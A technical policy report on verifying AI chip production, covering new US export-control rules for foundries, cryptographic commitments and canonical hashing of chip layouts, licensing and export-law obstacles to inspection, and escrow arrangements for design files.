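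Chinese companies had used the routes that BIS closed. Some obtained confirmation from independent packaging and testing companies that their chips were not controlled, then received the chips without a licence, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. A source quoted in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the new rule took effect. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made these designers' chips.

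TSMC responded within days. Two people familiar with its instructions told Reuters that it was halting affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below until the customer had a US licence. It would generally limit these customers to its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and did not comment on market rumours.

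Under the same guidance, TSMC's staff are to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which packaging houses they use and how the chips will be shipped. These checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. Before the change, The Straits Times reports, TSMC could establish that certain Chinese designs fell outside the controls by examining their computing power and other technical characteristics. TSMC can no longer rely on that examination for affected customers.

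Samsung also told Chinese customers that it would pause some shipments, according to 박, though the scale is unconfirmed. Samsung's customers include Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Makers of ordinary products may suffer too, as chips for smartphones, televisions and cars are among those at risk (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected Washington to license consumer phone chips but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production.

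### How far a foundry's check can be trusted

The public evidence does not settle whether foundries' checks had failed before the November amendment. Some customers may have lied, or packaging houses may have attested to transistor counts they had not properly confirmed. But the AI chips that got through may actually have had fewer than 30 billion transistors, in which case the checks worked and the limit was too high. The agency explained the amendment by saying it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries, which is consistent with either account.

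A foundry can report reliably on the physical chip, but less reliably on what the chip will do and who will finally use it. It also earns money from the customer it is checking. A tape-out register could therefore collect the physical facts from the foundry and leave questions of function to examiners whose income does not depend on the order.

The estimate of density times area would carry over well to an agreement between rivals. An inspector can measure a die on a wafer and compare its process with reference samples, so neither side would have to accept the foundry's figure. The lists of approved companies, however, rest on one government's judgement of whom to trust, and neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept the other's list of reliable designers.

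The American system also collects the least information about the companies an AI agreement would most need to cover. NVIDIA, AMD and Google's parent Alphabet are all approved designers, so foundries can leave their chips out of the quarterly reports. That makes sense if the goal is to find Chinese buyers behind unfamiliar names, but a verifier using the reports to count the world's AI chips would miss most of them.

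The rule is triggered by exports, whereas an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI chips would have to cover manufacture. A fab in Arizona that sells processors to an American company for use in the United States has nothing to attest under the rule. Chinese fabs that supply Chinese data centres do not report to Washington either. The agreement would have to cover both kinds of sale, and each government would need information about the other's production.

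Such an agreement could still borrow the presumption and treat any design above a certain size on an advanced process as an AI chip until its owner showed otherwise, whatever the owner's nationality. Escrow would let the owner rebut the presumption without being on a government's list. A Chinese designer of phone chips, which now has to apply for a licence, could let an examiner search its layout for large arrays of multipliers. NVIDIA would have to accept the same search for any large chip it declared as something other than an AI processor.

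## Fixing a design file so that later changes show

Searching a layout for multipliers would prove little if the owner could wait until inspectors grew suspicious and then choose which file to hand over. A commitment lodged at tape-out fixes the file before anyone knows which designs inspectors will question.

### How a commitment works

A commitment starts from a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short value, typically of 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different value. The designer adds a long random number to the file, hashes the two together and sends the result to the verifier:

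commitment = H(random number, file)

The verifier records the value with the date. To open the commitment later, the designer supplies the file and the random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the values match, the file is the one the designer had at tape-out.

Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, requires a secure commitment to be binding and hiding. Binding protects the verifier against substitution, because the designer cannot find a different file that opens the same commitment. Hiding protects the designer, because nobody can work out the file from the commitment. According to *Trust but Verify* (2021), which applies commitments to travel data, binding comes from the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash, while hiding also depends on choosing the random number well. Without that number, anyone could hash a guess and see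 whether it matched. Nobody will guess a whole processor, but someone could guess a blank region or a standard memory block.

The verifier's time stamp shows that the commitment existed by a certain day. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) settles who owns a layout in a similar way. The owner registers a commitment to a secret key before releasing the design, so they cannot pick a convenient key afterwards. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, also show that a commitment is no older than a certain day by including in it a random number that an outside party has just generated.

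Finding two files with the same n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. For a 256-bit hash that is 2^128, far beyond any computer. The danger is a flaw in the hash function that makes such pairs easier to find. Researchers have produced two different PDFs with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A designer who could do the same with layouts could prepare an innocent file and a real one together, register their shared hash, and show inspectors the innocent one.

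Rival governments may also suspect each other's hash functions of hidden weaknesses. Perry's system joins the outputs of the American SHA-256 and a Russian function, so a cheat would have to break both. The United States and China could pair SHA-256 with China's SM3. Joining the outputs protects binding but not hiding, because if either function leaked information about the file, the joined output would leak it too. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that preserve both properties, and suggest making new commitments if doubts arise about a function already in use.

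### Why hashing the file itself fails

Chip companies already send checksums with their layouts. The University of Chicago's *Exporting to GDSII Format in MOSIS Design Process* tells designers to submit a checksum and a byte count to MOSIS, a service that arranges manufacture for small customers. MOSIS can reject a file that does not match. This check catches damage in transit but would not stop someone from cheating. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018), in *Layout Database File Control*, note that it is easy to construct two different files that share the kind of checksum OASIS offers.

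A cryptographic hash would stop that trick, but it would also reject files that describe the same chip, because it depends on the exact bytes in the file and not just the shapes they encode. Opening a GDSII file in design software and saving it again changes the hash, because the file contains its creation date. Software can also list the cells, the reusable pieces of a layout, in any order. One file may define a memory cell once and refer to it a million times, while another draws every copy in full. A wire can be a line with a width or a polygon, and the polygon can start at any corner and run in either direction.

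Converting a file to a format with different units can also change it. *Computer Aids for VLSI Design* gives the example of a file with 200 units to the micron. Software that converts this file to a format whose smallest unit is a hundredth of a micron has to round some coordinates.

An honest designer who converted an archive from GDSII to OASIS would therefore fail the verifier's check, and a dishonest one could blame any mismatch on a conversion. Engineers can instead overlay two layouts and keep only the areas that just one of them covers. But this comparison is slow and requires both files, so the verifier would have to hold the original from the start.

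### Hashing the shapes instead

The remedy is to convert every layout to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing down a given set of shapes, and hash that. The conversion has five steps:

1. Replace every reference to a cell with the cell's shapes, in their positions on the chip.
2. Convert all coordinates to the same unit and snap them to the same grid.
3. Merge shapes that overlap or touch on the same layer.
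4. List the corners of each outline from an agreed starting point in an agreed direction, and sort the outlines.
5. Hash each layer separately.

Two files can store the same strip of metal, 400 nanometres long and 100 wide, in different ways. One stores it as a polygon. The other uses OASIS, which has explicit support for rectangles, and happens to store the strip in two pieces. *OASIS vs. GDSII stream format efficiency* (Reich, Nakagawa and Boone, 2003) discusses OASIS's support for rectangles.

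| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | GDSII | OASIS |
| Unit | 1 nanometre | 0.5 nanometres |
| Stored shapes | One polygon: (0, 0), (400, 0), (400, 100), (0, 100) | Two rectangles: one at (0, 0), 500 wide and 200 high; one at (500, 0), 300 wide and 200 high |
| In nanometres | The same polygon | One at (0, 0), 250 wide and 100 high; one at (250, 0), 150 wide and 100 high |
| Merged, then listed clockwise from the lower left | (0, 0), (0, 100), (400, 100), (400, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 100), (400, 100), (400, 0) |

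The files share almost no numbers, so their plain hashes differ, but their canonical forms are identical and give the same hash. Lengthening the strip by one nanometre would change that hash completely.

Working software already does much of this. The code library documented in docs.rs' *klayout-geom 0.0.1* merges the shapes on a layer and lists each outline clockwise from its lowest, leftmost corner, so two sets of shapes covering the same area produce the same hash.

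Snapping corners to a grid can alter a design. The University of Chicago's guide warns that selecting a grid-snapping option during export "messed up our layout" and led to many design-rule errors. A registration system should use the grid that the foundry's process already requires. Every legitimate corner then lies on the grid, and the software can report any corner that doesn't instead of moving it.

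A signature meant to catch accidents may also be too weak for an agreement between rivals. *Device and method for comparing geometric files* (Benzakour, Morey-Chaisemartin and colleagues, 2021) describes a patented method that lists the vertical coordinates of a design's corners from left to right and hashes the list. In the simplest example, the list for a rectangle contains only the heights of its four corners, so a wider rectangle of the same height could give the same list. The method can also use MD5 as its hash function, which Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault describe as deprecated. To withstand a government that tries to cheat, a commitment needs to cover every coordinate and use a current hash function.

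Hashing each layer separately limits the effect of a change to the layer that changed. Koranne and Garg (2014), in *Canonical Signature Generation for Layout Design Data*, warn that someone could add one rogue layer to prevent software from recognising that two designs otherwise match. With separate hashes, the remaining layers would still match.

### What changes between tape-out and the mask

Even a perfect canonical hash of the designer's file will not match the data that drives the mask writer, because several companies legitimately alter the shapes before the data reaches it.

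| Change | Who usually makes it | Effect on the shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Merging licensed blocks | Foundry | Full circuits replace placeholders |
| Adding fill | Designer or foundry | Dummy shapes even out the density of each layer |
| Combining layers | Foundry or mask shop | Several drawn layers become one mask pattern |
| Optical proximity correction | Foundry or mask shop | Edges shift and tiny features appear, to offset distortion in printing |
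| Fracturing | Mask shop | Outlines split into simple pieces that the mask writer can draw |
| Respin | Designer | Some layers change after the first masks exist |

The designer's file may lack licensed blocks because their owners keep the layouts confidential. DiskMFR's *IP Merge in Semiconductor Design* describes how the foundry inserts these blocks into a customer's data before production. This step can add whole processor cores or memory controllers, so it matters far more to a verifier than the small adjustments that follow.

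Foundries and their customers divide the work of adding fill differently from one process to another. In the IBM process that the University of Chicago's guide covers, the foundry filled two of the layers itself, while the customer had to meet density rules on the upper metal layers. *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology* (2019), a guide for customers of the Indian foundry SCL, has the designer fill the transistor and metal layers. SCL also assigns each design a "silicon number", which the designer draws in the bottom-left corner of the layout. A verifier could require the declaration number in the same way. An inspector could then quickly look up a die's registered file, although the number would not show whether the surrounding circuits matched it.

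Combining layers can change what a drawing means. *Mebes Data Verification* (Garg, Saxena and Kumar, 2012) gives an example from the chipmaker Freescale in which nine drawn layers contribute to one mask and a tenth cuts shapes away. Someone who saw the drawn layers without the recipe for combining them might mistake a gap for a wire. The designer or foundry should therefore commit to the recipe along with the shapes.

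The result of optical correction depends on the method as well as the design. *MaskOpt* (2025), a dataset for training mask-design software, contains more than 220,000 small pieces of layout from five real chips. For each piece, it provides two masks made by different correction methods. A foundry that switched methods would produce different mask data for the same circuit.

Respins deliberately change the circuit, but often only part of it. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault explain that a fix usually alters a few metal layers, which saves on masks and lets the fab use wafers it has already processed up to those layers. The mask team has to confirm that everything underneath is identical. It can do this with layer hashes, without retrieving the original archive, and a verifier could use the same hashes to check that revision B changed only the layers its declaration lists. Revision B's commitment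 could also include revision A's, much as Perry links successive records of a warhead, so that nobody could later remove or replace an earlier version unnoticed.

### Which file to register

*From GDSII to Wafer (2026)*, which describes the manufacture of quantum chips, calls the layout file the "single authoritative source" for all later manufacturing data. That is a reason to register the designer's file. It is created first, the designer can take responsibility for it, and its shapes still correspond closely to the circuit. But where a licensed block is missing, the file contains only a placeholder. If the designer commits to that file, the verifier will have no record of what later fills the placeholder, which could be a large array of multipliers.

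The merged file, with licensed blocks and fill in place, closes that gap. It is the first complete description of the die, not yet distorted by optical correction, and an examiner could use it to recover the whole circuit. However, the designer may never see this file, in which case only the foundry can vouch for it.

Mask-writer data is the closest record to the physical masks, so it would be the most useful for checking them. It is also the largest record and the hardest to interpret, and its hash would change whenever the foundry improved its correction recipe. If an agreement allowed only one commitment, the merged file would be the best choice. Two commitments, one from the designer and one from the foundry, would be better because together they show who introduced a change. Inspectors who intended to examine masks would want a third, for the mask-writer data.

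Someone must also attest to the steps between these files. The designer would sign the commitment to its own layout, and each IP supplier would sign one for its block. The foundry would state that the merged file contains only the designer's shapes, those blocks and fill. The mask maker would state which recipe it used to turn the merged file into mask data. *Silicon Provenance*, from the semiconductor industry's trade association SEMI, describes a similar chain of signatures and hashes from design files to finished silicon, with independent validation.

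A signature identifies who made a statement but does not prove that it is true, and a foundry with its own mask shop would be signing as both foundry and mask maker. An examiner would therefore need to repeat some of the steps. Merging is simple to test, because removing the fill and the licensed blocks should leave exactly the designer's shapes.

Testing optical correction is harder, but Garg and colleagues describe a way to do it. Freescale's design team repeated the layer-combining steps on its own file, converted the mask data back to GDSII and overlaid the two. The differences consisted of optical corrections and any mistakes. The software then shrank every difference by a set amount and grew it back, which removed the small corrections and left larger differences for an engineer to examine. The mask team started making plates only after the design team approved the result.

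Freescale was looking for honest errors, such as a mask team using the wrong version of a file. A verifier looking for deception would have to set the shrinking distance carefully, because alterations smaller than that distance disappear along with the corrections. On recent processes, where corrections reshape patterns more heavily, the verifier might have to rerun the foundry's correction recipe. That would require some of the layout around the region under test, since neighbouring shapes affect how each one prints.

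### Opening one region at a time

With a single hash of the whole layout, the designer must reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues faced the same problem with a declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. They divided the map into 151,200 points and gave each its own place in a hash tree, so the government could reveal one site without exposing the others.

A chip layout suits this method. Suppose a design has 64 layers, and the designer cuts each into 128 columns and 128 rows. That makes 64 × 128 × 128 = 1,048,576 tiles, or 2²⁰. The designer hashes each tile together with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs to get 524,288 values, then hashes those in pairs, and so on. After 20 rounds of pairing, one value remains, and the designer registers it as the commitment.

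To open a tile, the designer supplies its shapes, its random number and 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The verifier hashes the tile, combines the result with the first supplied hash, combines that result with the second, and so on through all 20. If the final value matches the registered one, the tile belongs to the original layout. The 20 hashes are 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, and do not reveal the contents of any other tile.

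On the 24 × 30 millimetre die in the specimen declaration, each tile would measure about 0.19 by 0.23 millimetres, with room for nearly nine million transistors. A designer who wanted to reveal less at a time could cut each layer into 1,024 columns and 1,024 rows, so that each tile covered about 140,000 transistors. There would be 64 times as many tiles, but the number of hashes needed to open one would rise only from 20 to 26.

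An examiner usually needs all 64 layers of a region to understand its circuit, so the arrangement of the tree affects how many hashes an inspection needs. If the designer groups the tiles by region, opening all the layers of one region takes 64 tiles and 14 hashes, while opening a complete layer takes 98,304 hashes, or about three megabytes. If the designer groups them by layer, a complete layer takes six hashes and a region through all the layers takes 896. The hashes are tiny compared with the layout in every case, so the parties could choose whichever arrangement suited their inspections.

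Each tile needs its own random number because many tiles are easy to guess. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault propose a file that lists a plain checksum for every window of every layer, and consider it safe to send to any partner. Someone with that list could test guesses about a window, for example by hashing a blank area or a familiar memory pattern. Perry's system avoids this by calculating each random number from a secret key and the item's position. A chip designer using the same method would need to store one key instead of a million numbers. For a respin, the designer could reuse the numbers for unchanged tiles, so that their hashes stayed the same and the verifier could see which parts had changed.

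### Decoy files and false descriptions

A commitment proves that a file has not changed since the designer registered it, but not that the designer described the file truthfully or that the foundry used it. A company could register the layout of a network switch and send the foundry the layout of an AI processor. Months later it could still open the commitment, because the switch file would be unchanged. The foundry's separate commitment would expose the switch file as a decoy, unless the foundry was part of the scheme.

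The company could also register the real AI processor design and call it a switch. Every hash from tape-out to mask would then match, so only an examiner who looked at the circuits could discover the lie.

Perry's warhead system also depends on accurate initial records. Perry argues that the United States and Russia have their own reasons to keep their weapons inventories correct, since a false second set of books could lead them to lose track of a warhead. A chip designer likewise needs its production layout to be correct, but it has no reason to care about the accuracy of a decoy it never intends to manufacture.

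Cankaya's related proposal, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, is for TSMC to publish a hash-tree commitment to its records of the identifiers inside individual chips. Cankaya concedes that the records could be false from the outset but considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to hide production before governments had much reason to want secret chips. Tape-out declarations lack that protection, because companies would file them after the agreement took effect, knowing what inspectors were looking for.

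Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to test whether a declaration is correct and complete. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether its original commitment included them. Similarly, an inspector who found an unfamiliar mask set at a fab could ask the foundry which registered file it came from, then choose several regions of that file for the foundry to open and compare them with the masks. If the foundry could not name a file, or the opened regions did not match, the masks would belong to an unregistered design.

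## Who owns the contents of a design file, and who may see them

When an inspector asks to open part of a layout, the circuits in it will often belong to someone other than the company that filed the declaration. Designers license much of a modern chip from other companies, on terms that specify who else may see it. A designer or foundry that gave the file to a verifier without permission could therefore breach several contracts at once.

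### The owners inside one layout

The specimen declaration lists five companies with a stake in the die: its owner, the partner that did the layout, the foundry and two suppliers of circuit blocks. Their property might divide like this:

| Part of the layout | Owner | What the designer has |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix circuits and other custom logic | Company A | Everything |
| Links to other chips | Company B, the layout partner | Whatever B chooses to share |
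| Processor cores | Company E | A circuit description, sometimes encrypted |
| Memory controllers | Company F | A circuit description or a finished block |
| Standard cells and memory blocks | Foundry C or a library supplier | Full layouts or outlines |
| Wire widths, gaps and layer structure | Foundry C | The rules in the process design kit |

These parts are mixed together in the layout. A processor core that arrives as a circuit description has no shape until design software builds it out of standard cells, which the software may mix with the designer's own logic. Anyone who measures the narrowest wires and smallest gaps in any area learns something about what the foundry's process allows, so even a region with only Company A's circuits would expose some of Company C's secrets.

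The law gives chip layouts their own form of property right. The *Commercial IP Technology License Agreement* from Rambus, which licenses circuit designs, covers semiconductor topography and mask-work rights as well as copyright and trade secrets. If a layout leaks, its owner can still enforce the topography right against copiers, but trade-secret protection ends once the information becomes public, so licences devote a lot of space to who may see the file.

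### Why some blocks arrive as outlines

A designer can place a block without knowing what is inside it, because the layout software needs only the block's outline, the positions of its connections and the areas that other wires must avoid. Whoever makes the masks, however, needs all the shapes in the block.

Arm's *Annex 1 RDA Technologies Limited PIPD Technology* (2012) licensed cell libraries for TSMC's 40-nanometre process to a chip designer. It lists the cells' outlines and full layouts, with codes for who may receive each. The outlines are marked D and the full layouts D and M, which appear to stand for designers and manufacturers. A companion licence for a processor core, Arm's *Annex 1 RDA Technologies Limited Cortex-A5 UP / Cortex-A5MP / Cortex-A5 FPU* (2012), marks the core's source code only D, so the manufacturer apparently had no right to it.

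RDA received the full cell layouts. When a supplier instead sends a block's layout only to the foundry, fewer people can copy the block, but the designer has no complete file to put in escrow. A verifier would have to get the merged file from the foundry, and the foundry would need permission from both the designer and the owners of the hidden blocks.

### What the licences allow

Synopsys' *End-User Software License and Maintenance Agreement* (2014) lets a customer send licensed circuits to a foundry as a netlist or in GDSII format, but only as part of the customer's own chip design and only for manufacture. The foundry must accept secrecy terms at least as strict as the customer's. A clause that Law Insider's *Third Party Manufacturers* found in five contracts similarly allows licensed cores to reach a manufacturer only inside the layout file for the complete product. A licence on Efabless,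 a chip-design platform, forbids disclosure to any third party except an authorised foundry. A verifier would not be a foundry and would not want the file for manufacturing.

Keeping the file for years would also conflict with licence clauses that require confidential material to be returned or destroyed. Arm's *Technology License Agreement* (2001) with the Korean chipmaker Hynix required an outside manufacturer to return Arm's confidential materials by the time it finished making the chips. Rambus requires customers to destroy their copies when a licence ends, unless they keep the right to go on making the product. An escrow archive would need an exemption from both kinds of clause.

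Examining the file could break another license term, a ban on reverse engineering. Synopsys forbids its customers to reverse engineer its products or let anyone else do so, and Rambus has a similar ban. An examiner who extracted a netlist from the layout to find out what a chip does would arguably be reverse engineering every licensed block in it.

The extraction also requires the foundry's rule files. Pragmatic Semiconductor's *Design Kit Licence Agreement* (2023) limits access to listed groups, such as the customer's employees, students and subcontractors, who need the kit for the agreed purpose. Anyone else needs Pragmatic's written approval. A Synopsys executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The Challenges Of Group Design Projects* says foundries put new organisations through legal and security checks before releasing a kit, and gives two months as an example of how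 long certification might take. A verifier would have to complete those checks with each foundry before its first inspection.

Rambus makes an exception for laboratories that certify a product's security. Customers may show such a laboratory Rambus's circuits if it accepts equally strict secrecy terms and the staff with access do not design competing kinds of circuit block. The customer remains liable for anything the laboratory does wrong. An AI verifier would need similar access for a different job, and the clause shows that at least one supplier will let outside examiners see its circuits on suitable terms.

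Some suppliers already keep private records of tape-outs. RDA, for example, had to report each chip that used Arm's cells to Arm within 30 days of the end of each quarter, giving the part number, foundry, process, tape-out status, date of the last tape-out and number of wafers. It also had to leave Arm's identifying tags in a particular text layer of the GDSII file and tell TSMC that the chip contained Arm technology. Arm could audit the relevant records once a year. A verifier could compare such reports with declarations, and a supplier that expected payment for each design would have its own reason to look for unreported designs.

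### Whose consent a verifier would need

To get the merged file for the specimen chip, a verifier would need the consent of Companies A, B, C, E and F. It would not need the packaging house's consent, because the packaging house owns nothing inside the die. If an outside supplier provided the standard cells, that supplier would also have to consent.

These companies may themselves license technology from other owners. Synopsys does, and its agreement lets those licensors enforce its restrictions directly against the customer. Company A might not know who they are. The "Third-party IP" line in a declaration would therefore be a useful but incomplete list of who could object.

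If Company A deposited only its own version of the file, with outlines in place of hidden blocks, the owners of those blocks would have less to object to, but the deposit would need only one or two fewer signatures. Company C would still have to agree to show its process rules, and the verifier could not see what is inside the outlines.

A commitment is much easier to permit, since it does not reveal the circuits. Synopsys restricts how customers use its confidential information as well as whom they show it to, so a cautious lawyer might still ask for permission to compute the commitment. But collection of commitments could start under an agreement while the parties negotiated access to the files.

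### Encrypted circuit descriptions

Suppliers can encrypt a circuit description under the IEEE 1735 standard so that customers can use it without reading it. The customer's design software decrypts the description internally and builds the circuit without displaying the text. The file also contains separate instructions for the software on what the customer may do with the description.

*Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (Chhotaray, Nahiyan et al., 2017) showed that flaws in the standard could let an attacker recover the entire hidden description. One method relies on padding, the filler that brings a message up to the length the encryption requires. An attacker alters the encrypted file, gives it to the design software and watches for a padding error. Each response reveals a little about the description, and after enough attempts the attacker can reconstruct it. Another method uses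 the software's syntax error messages in the same way.

The flaws also allowed tampering. The security coordination centre CERT/CC listed ways to insert malicious circuits into encrypted blocks. SecurityWeek's list of the seven vulnerabilities includes some that let an attacker change a refused licence into a granted one or remove access limits.

Software makers can prevent the decryption attacks by making every failed attempt produce the same error, and can detect tampering by checking each file for changes before using it. These fixes do not protect every old design block, because someone who kept the flawed software could still use it to decrypt files made for it. A verifier relying on IEEE 1735 would need to know which versions of the standard and the software each supplier had used.

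Encryption of this kind does little to protect a supplier's secrets in escrow. It hides the circuit description, but the foundry needs readable shapes, and an examiner with those shapes can recover much of what the supplier encrypted. Suppliers that withhold their source code even from paying customers are therefore likely to be among the strongest opponents of layout inspections. Encryption also makes the declaration less reliable, because a designer who cannot read a block has to trust the supplier's account of what it does.

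### When an inspection counts as an export

Showing a layout to a foreign inspector can be an export even if the file never leaves the country. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, and letting someone read a file can count as release. A layout contains information needed to produce a chip, so the layout of a controlled AI chip will normally be controlled technology. Showing one to a Chinese inspector in California could require a US licence.

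Design licences repeat these restrictions. Synopsys forbids customers to transfer certain controlled technology to nationals of listed countries, including China, without US permission. Rambus warns that US, European and other governments may restrict its technology. Its customers are responsible for obtaining every approval and must cover Rambus's costs if they break the rules. A layout with blocks from several countries may need clearance from more than one government.

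Export restrictions on a design file depend partly on what the chip can do, which may be what the inspector is trying to find out. When the designer has declared a network switch but the inspector suspects an AI processor, export officials could apply looser rules if they believe the designer than if they believe the inspector. A government that wanted to protect a company could also delay the licence and blame its export law.

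The parties could avoid both problems by giving the verifier standing permission to receive any registered layout, whatever its classification. US export rules already have exceptions for nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments would probably still argue about examiners' nationalities, because the permission would let a rival's citizens study designs that export controls are supposed to keep from that rival.

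### The 2021 request for supply-chain data

During the chip shortage of 2021, the US government asked foundries for much less information than a layout contains and still met resistance over customer secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) contained 13 questions for chip producers and their suppliers and another 13 for chip buyers. The agency asked producers to describe their manufacturing processes, stocks, delays and spare capacity. For the products with the largest backlogs, it also asked them to name the top three customers and estimate each one's share of sales. Companies could mark answers as confidential, and the agency promised not to publish those.

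The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act if companies did not cooperate. According to Gadgets 360 (2021), Taiwan's government said it would back domestic firms that received "unreasonable requests".

TSMC filed three documents, two of them confidential. Its public form gave figures for different types of chip but omitted customer names, inventories and the main bottlenecks, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The confidential documents could have held more, but TSMC said no part of its response contained customer-specific information.

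Samsung withheld customer information too. It cited "contractual obligations" and said it had consulted the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung also left out its inventory levels and marked everything it submitted as confidential. Samsung and its Korean competitor SK Hynix grouped sales by what the chips were for rather than by client, according to Daum's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information*.

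The government still got much of the information it wanted. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported more than 150 responses, including ones from nearly every major chipmaker, and praised their quality. The responses showed that buyers' median stock of hard-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. The department said it was following up with companies that had answered less fully.

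Grouped figures are enough to find a shortage, but a verifier needs to know about particular customers and designs. The companies withheld that kind of information even though they could submit it confidentially and had been threatened with compulsion. The episode does not show how they would have responded to a legal order, though. Samsung's contracts may well have contained exceptions for compulsory disclosure that a voluntary request did not trigger.

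The foundry due-diligence rule is some evidence that compulsion makes a difference, because foundries must now report some customers' names and quantities. However, contracts were one reason the agency did not rely on design files.

### A law that overrides the contracts

Governments could require designers and foundries to deposit layouts regardless of what their contracts say. This is the surest way to cover designs already under licence, because it does not require every owner to agree.

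Some licences already allow for such a law. Rambus expects customers to notify it when law or regulation requires disclosure, so that it can seek a protective order. Synopsys allows disclosure needed to comply with a valid court order or subpoena. A letter from a verifier would not qualify, so the law would have to provide for court orders or subpoenas. Synopsys may also contest an order, with the customer's cooperation, which could delay an urgent inspection for months. The law could limit delays by having courts settle objections when the file enters escrow, before anyone has a reason to open it.

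A national law would protect a company mainly in that country's courts. If the United States and China signed an agreement but Britain did not, a designer that obeyed an American order could still face a claim in Britain from Arm, whose processor cores were in the file. The agreement would therefore need to include the home countries of the main IP suppliers and foundries, as well as those of the companies that design AI chips.

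### Consent clauses in new licences

Suppliers could instead add a clause to their licences that lets customers deposit licensed circuits with a recognised custodian and lets examiners analyse them for verification. The clause would need to lift the bans on reverse engineering and long-term storage for that purpose. It would tell suppliers the conditions in advance and leave less to dispute in court than a law that overrode contracts in general terms.

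Adding the clause to old licences would require amending them. Synopsys and Rambus both require signatures from both parties for any amendment, and a supplier might charge for its signature. The clause could come in fairly quickly with new designs. Rambus generally treats each circuit that a customer tapes out as a separate use, so a customer starting another chip will often need a new order, which could include the consent. But Rambus does not count a revision that only fixes errors as a new use, so such respins could continue under the old terms for years.

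Competition could also discourage suppliers from accepting the clause, because a supplier that refused it could advertise better protection than its rivals. Governments could remove that advantage by requiring the clause in every licence for chips made on an advanced process.

### Secrecy agreements with the verifier

The verifier could also sign secrecy agreements with suppliers and foundries. Owners would then have promises from the verifier itself, instead of relying on each customer to control what the verifier does. The agreements could cover existing designs if they included the owner's written approval, which Synopsys recognises as one route to disclosure.

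General agreements with suppliers could keep the number of permissions manageable. If 1,000 designs each contained blocks from five suppliers, and 40 suppliers owned all those blocks, 40 general agreements would be enough, whereas asking permission design by design would take 5,000 decisions. A single important supplier could still refuse and block access to every chip that contained its circuits.

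Suppliers would also want to know who the examiners were. Arm's 2012 licence prevents RDA from sharing the cell library with designers that compete with TSMC, and it lists Samsung and China's SMIC among those competitors. Rambus bars its competitors from acting as subcontractors. An inspector on loan from a government that owns shares in a chipmaker might not count as a competitor under such a clause, but the supplier would have good reason to object. The verifier could ban examiners from working for chip companies for some years afterwards, though that would make experts harder to recruit.

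### Who pays if a design leaks

Existing licences can make a chip designer liable for what its contractors do. Arm's 2001 agreement treats a manufacturer's breach of secrecy as the customer's own, lets Arm end the licence and makes the customer cover all of Arm's losses. Rambus also holds its customers liable for their subcontractors. If similar terms applied to a verifier, a designer that cooperated with an inspection could have to cover the licensor's losses and lose the right to sell its chip because an examiner leaked the file.

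A law or agreement should therefore release the designer and foundry from liability for deposits they had to make, and let the owners claim against the verifier. Being liable would give the verifier a reason to guard the files well, but it would not authorise anyone to disclose them, so this measure could cover existing designs only in combination with one of the others.

Suppliers could find it hard to collect compensation for a leak. International bodies often have immunity from lawsuits, so governments would have to waive it or set up a compensation fund. A supplier would also have to show that the leak came from the verifier and not from a designer, foundry or mask shop that held the same layout shapes. If a competitor had used the design to catch up by a year, the loss could be far larger than the verifier's budget. Synopsys already makes customers agree that money would not be an adequate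 remedy for a serious breach. Owners will therefore probably press for limits on how much of a layout any examiner can see.

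## Escrow and inspection without handing over the design

The strictest limit on access would let inspectors check a layout file without seeing it. A custodian would keep the file closed, and a program that both sides had agreed on would measure it and release a few numbers. The parties must first agree on who holds the file and who can open it.

### Three ways to keep the file

| | Neutral vault | Sealed copy on site | Encrypted copy, divided key |
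|---|---|---|---|
| Who can open it | The custodian | Inspectors and the company together | Any three of five key-holders |
| Trigger | A panel approves the inspectors' request | An inspection visit | Three key-holders accept the request |
| One theft | Could expose every design in the vault | Exposes designs that the site already held | Exposes nothing readable |
| One refusal | Matters only if it comes from the custodian or its host government | Blocks access | Blocks nothing |

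A vault run by an international body, or by a firm in a country both sides accept, is the simplest of the three. A designer could not keep it closed by refusing to cooperate. But it would hold the secrets of rival companies and governments in one building, where the host government could seize them.

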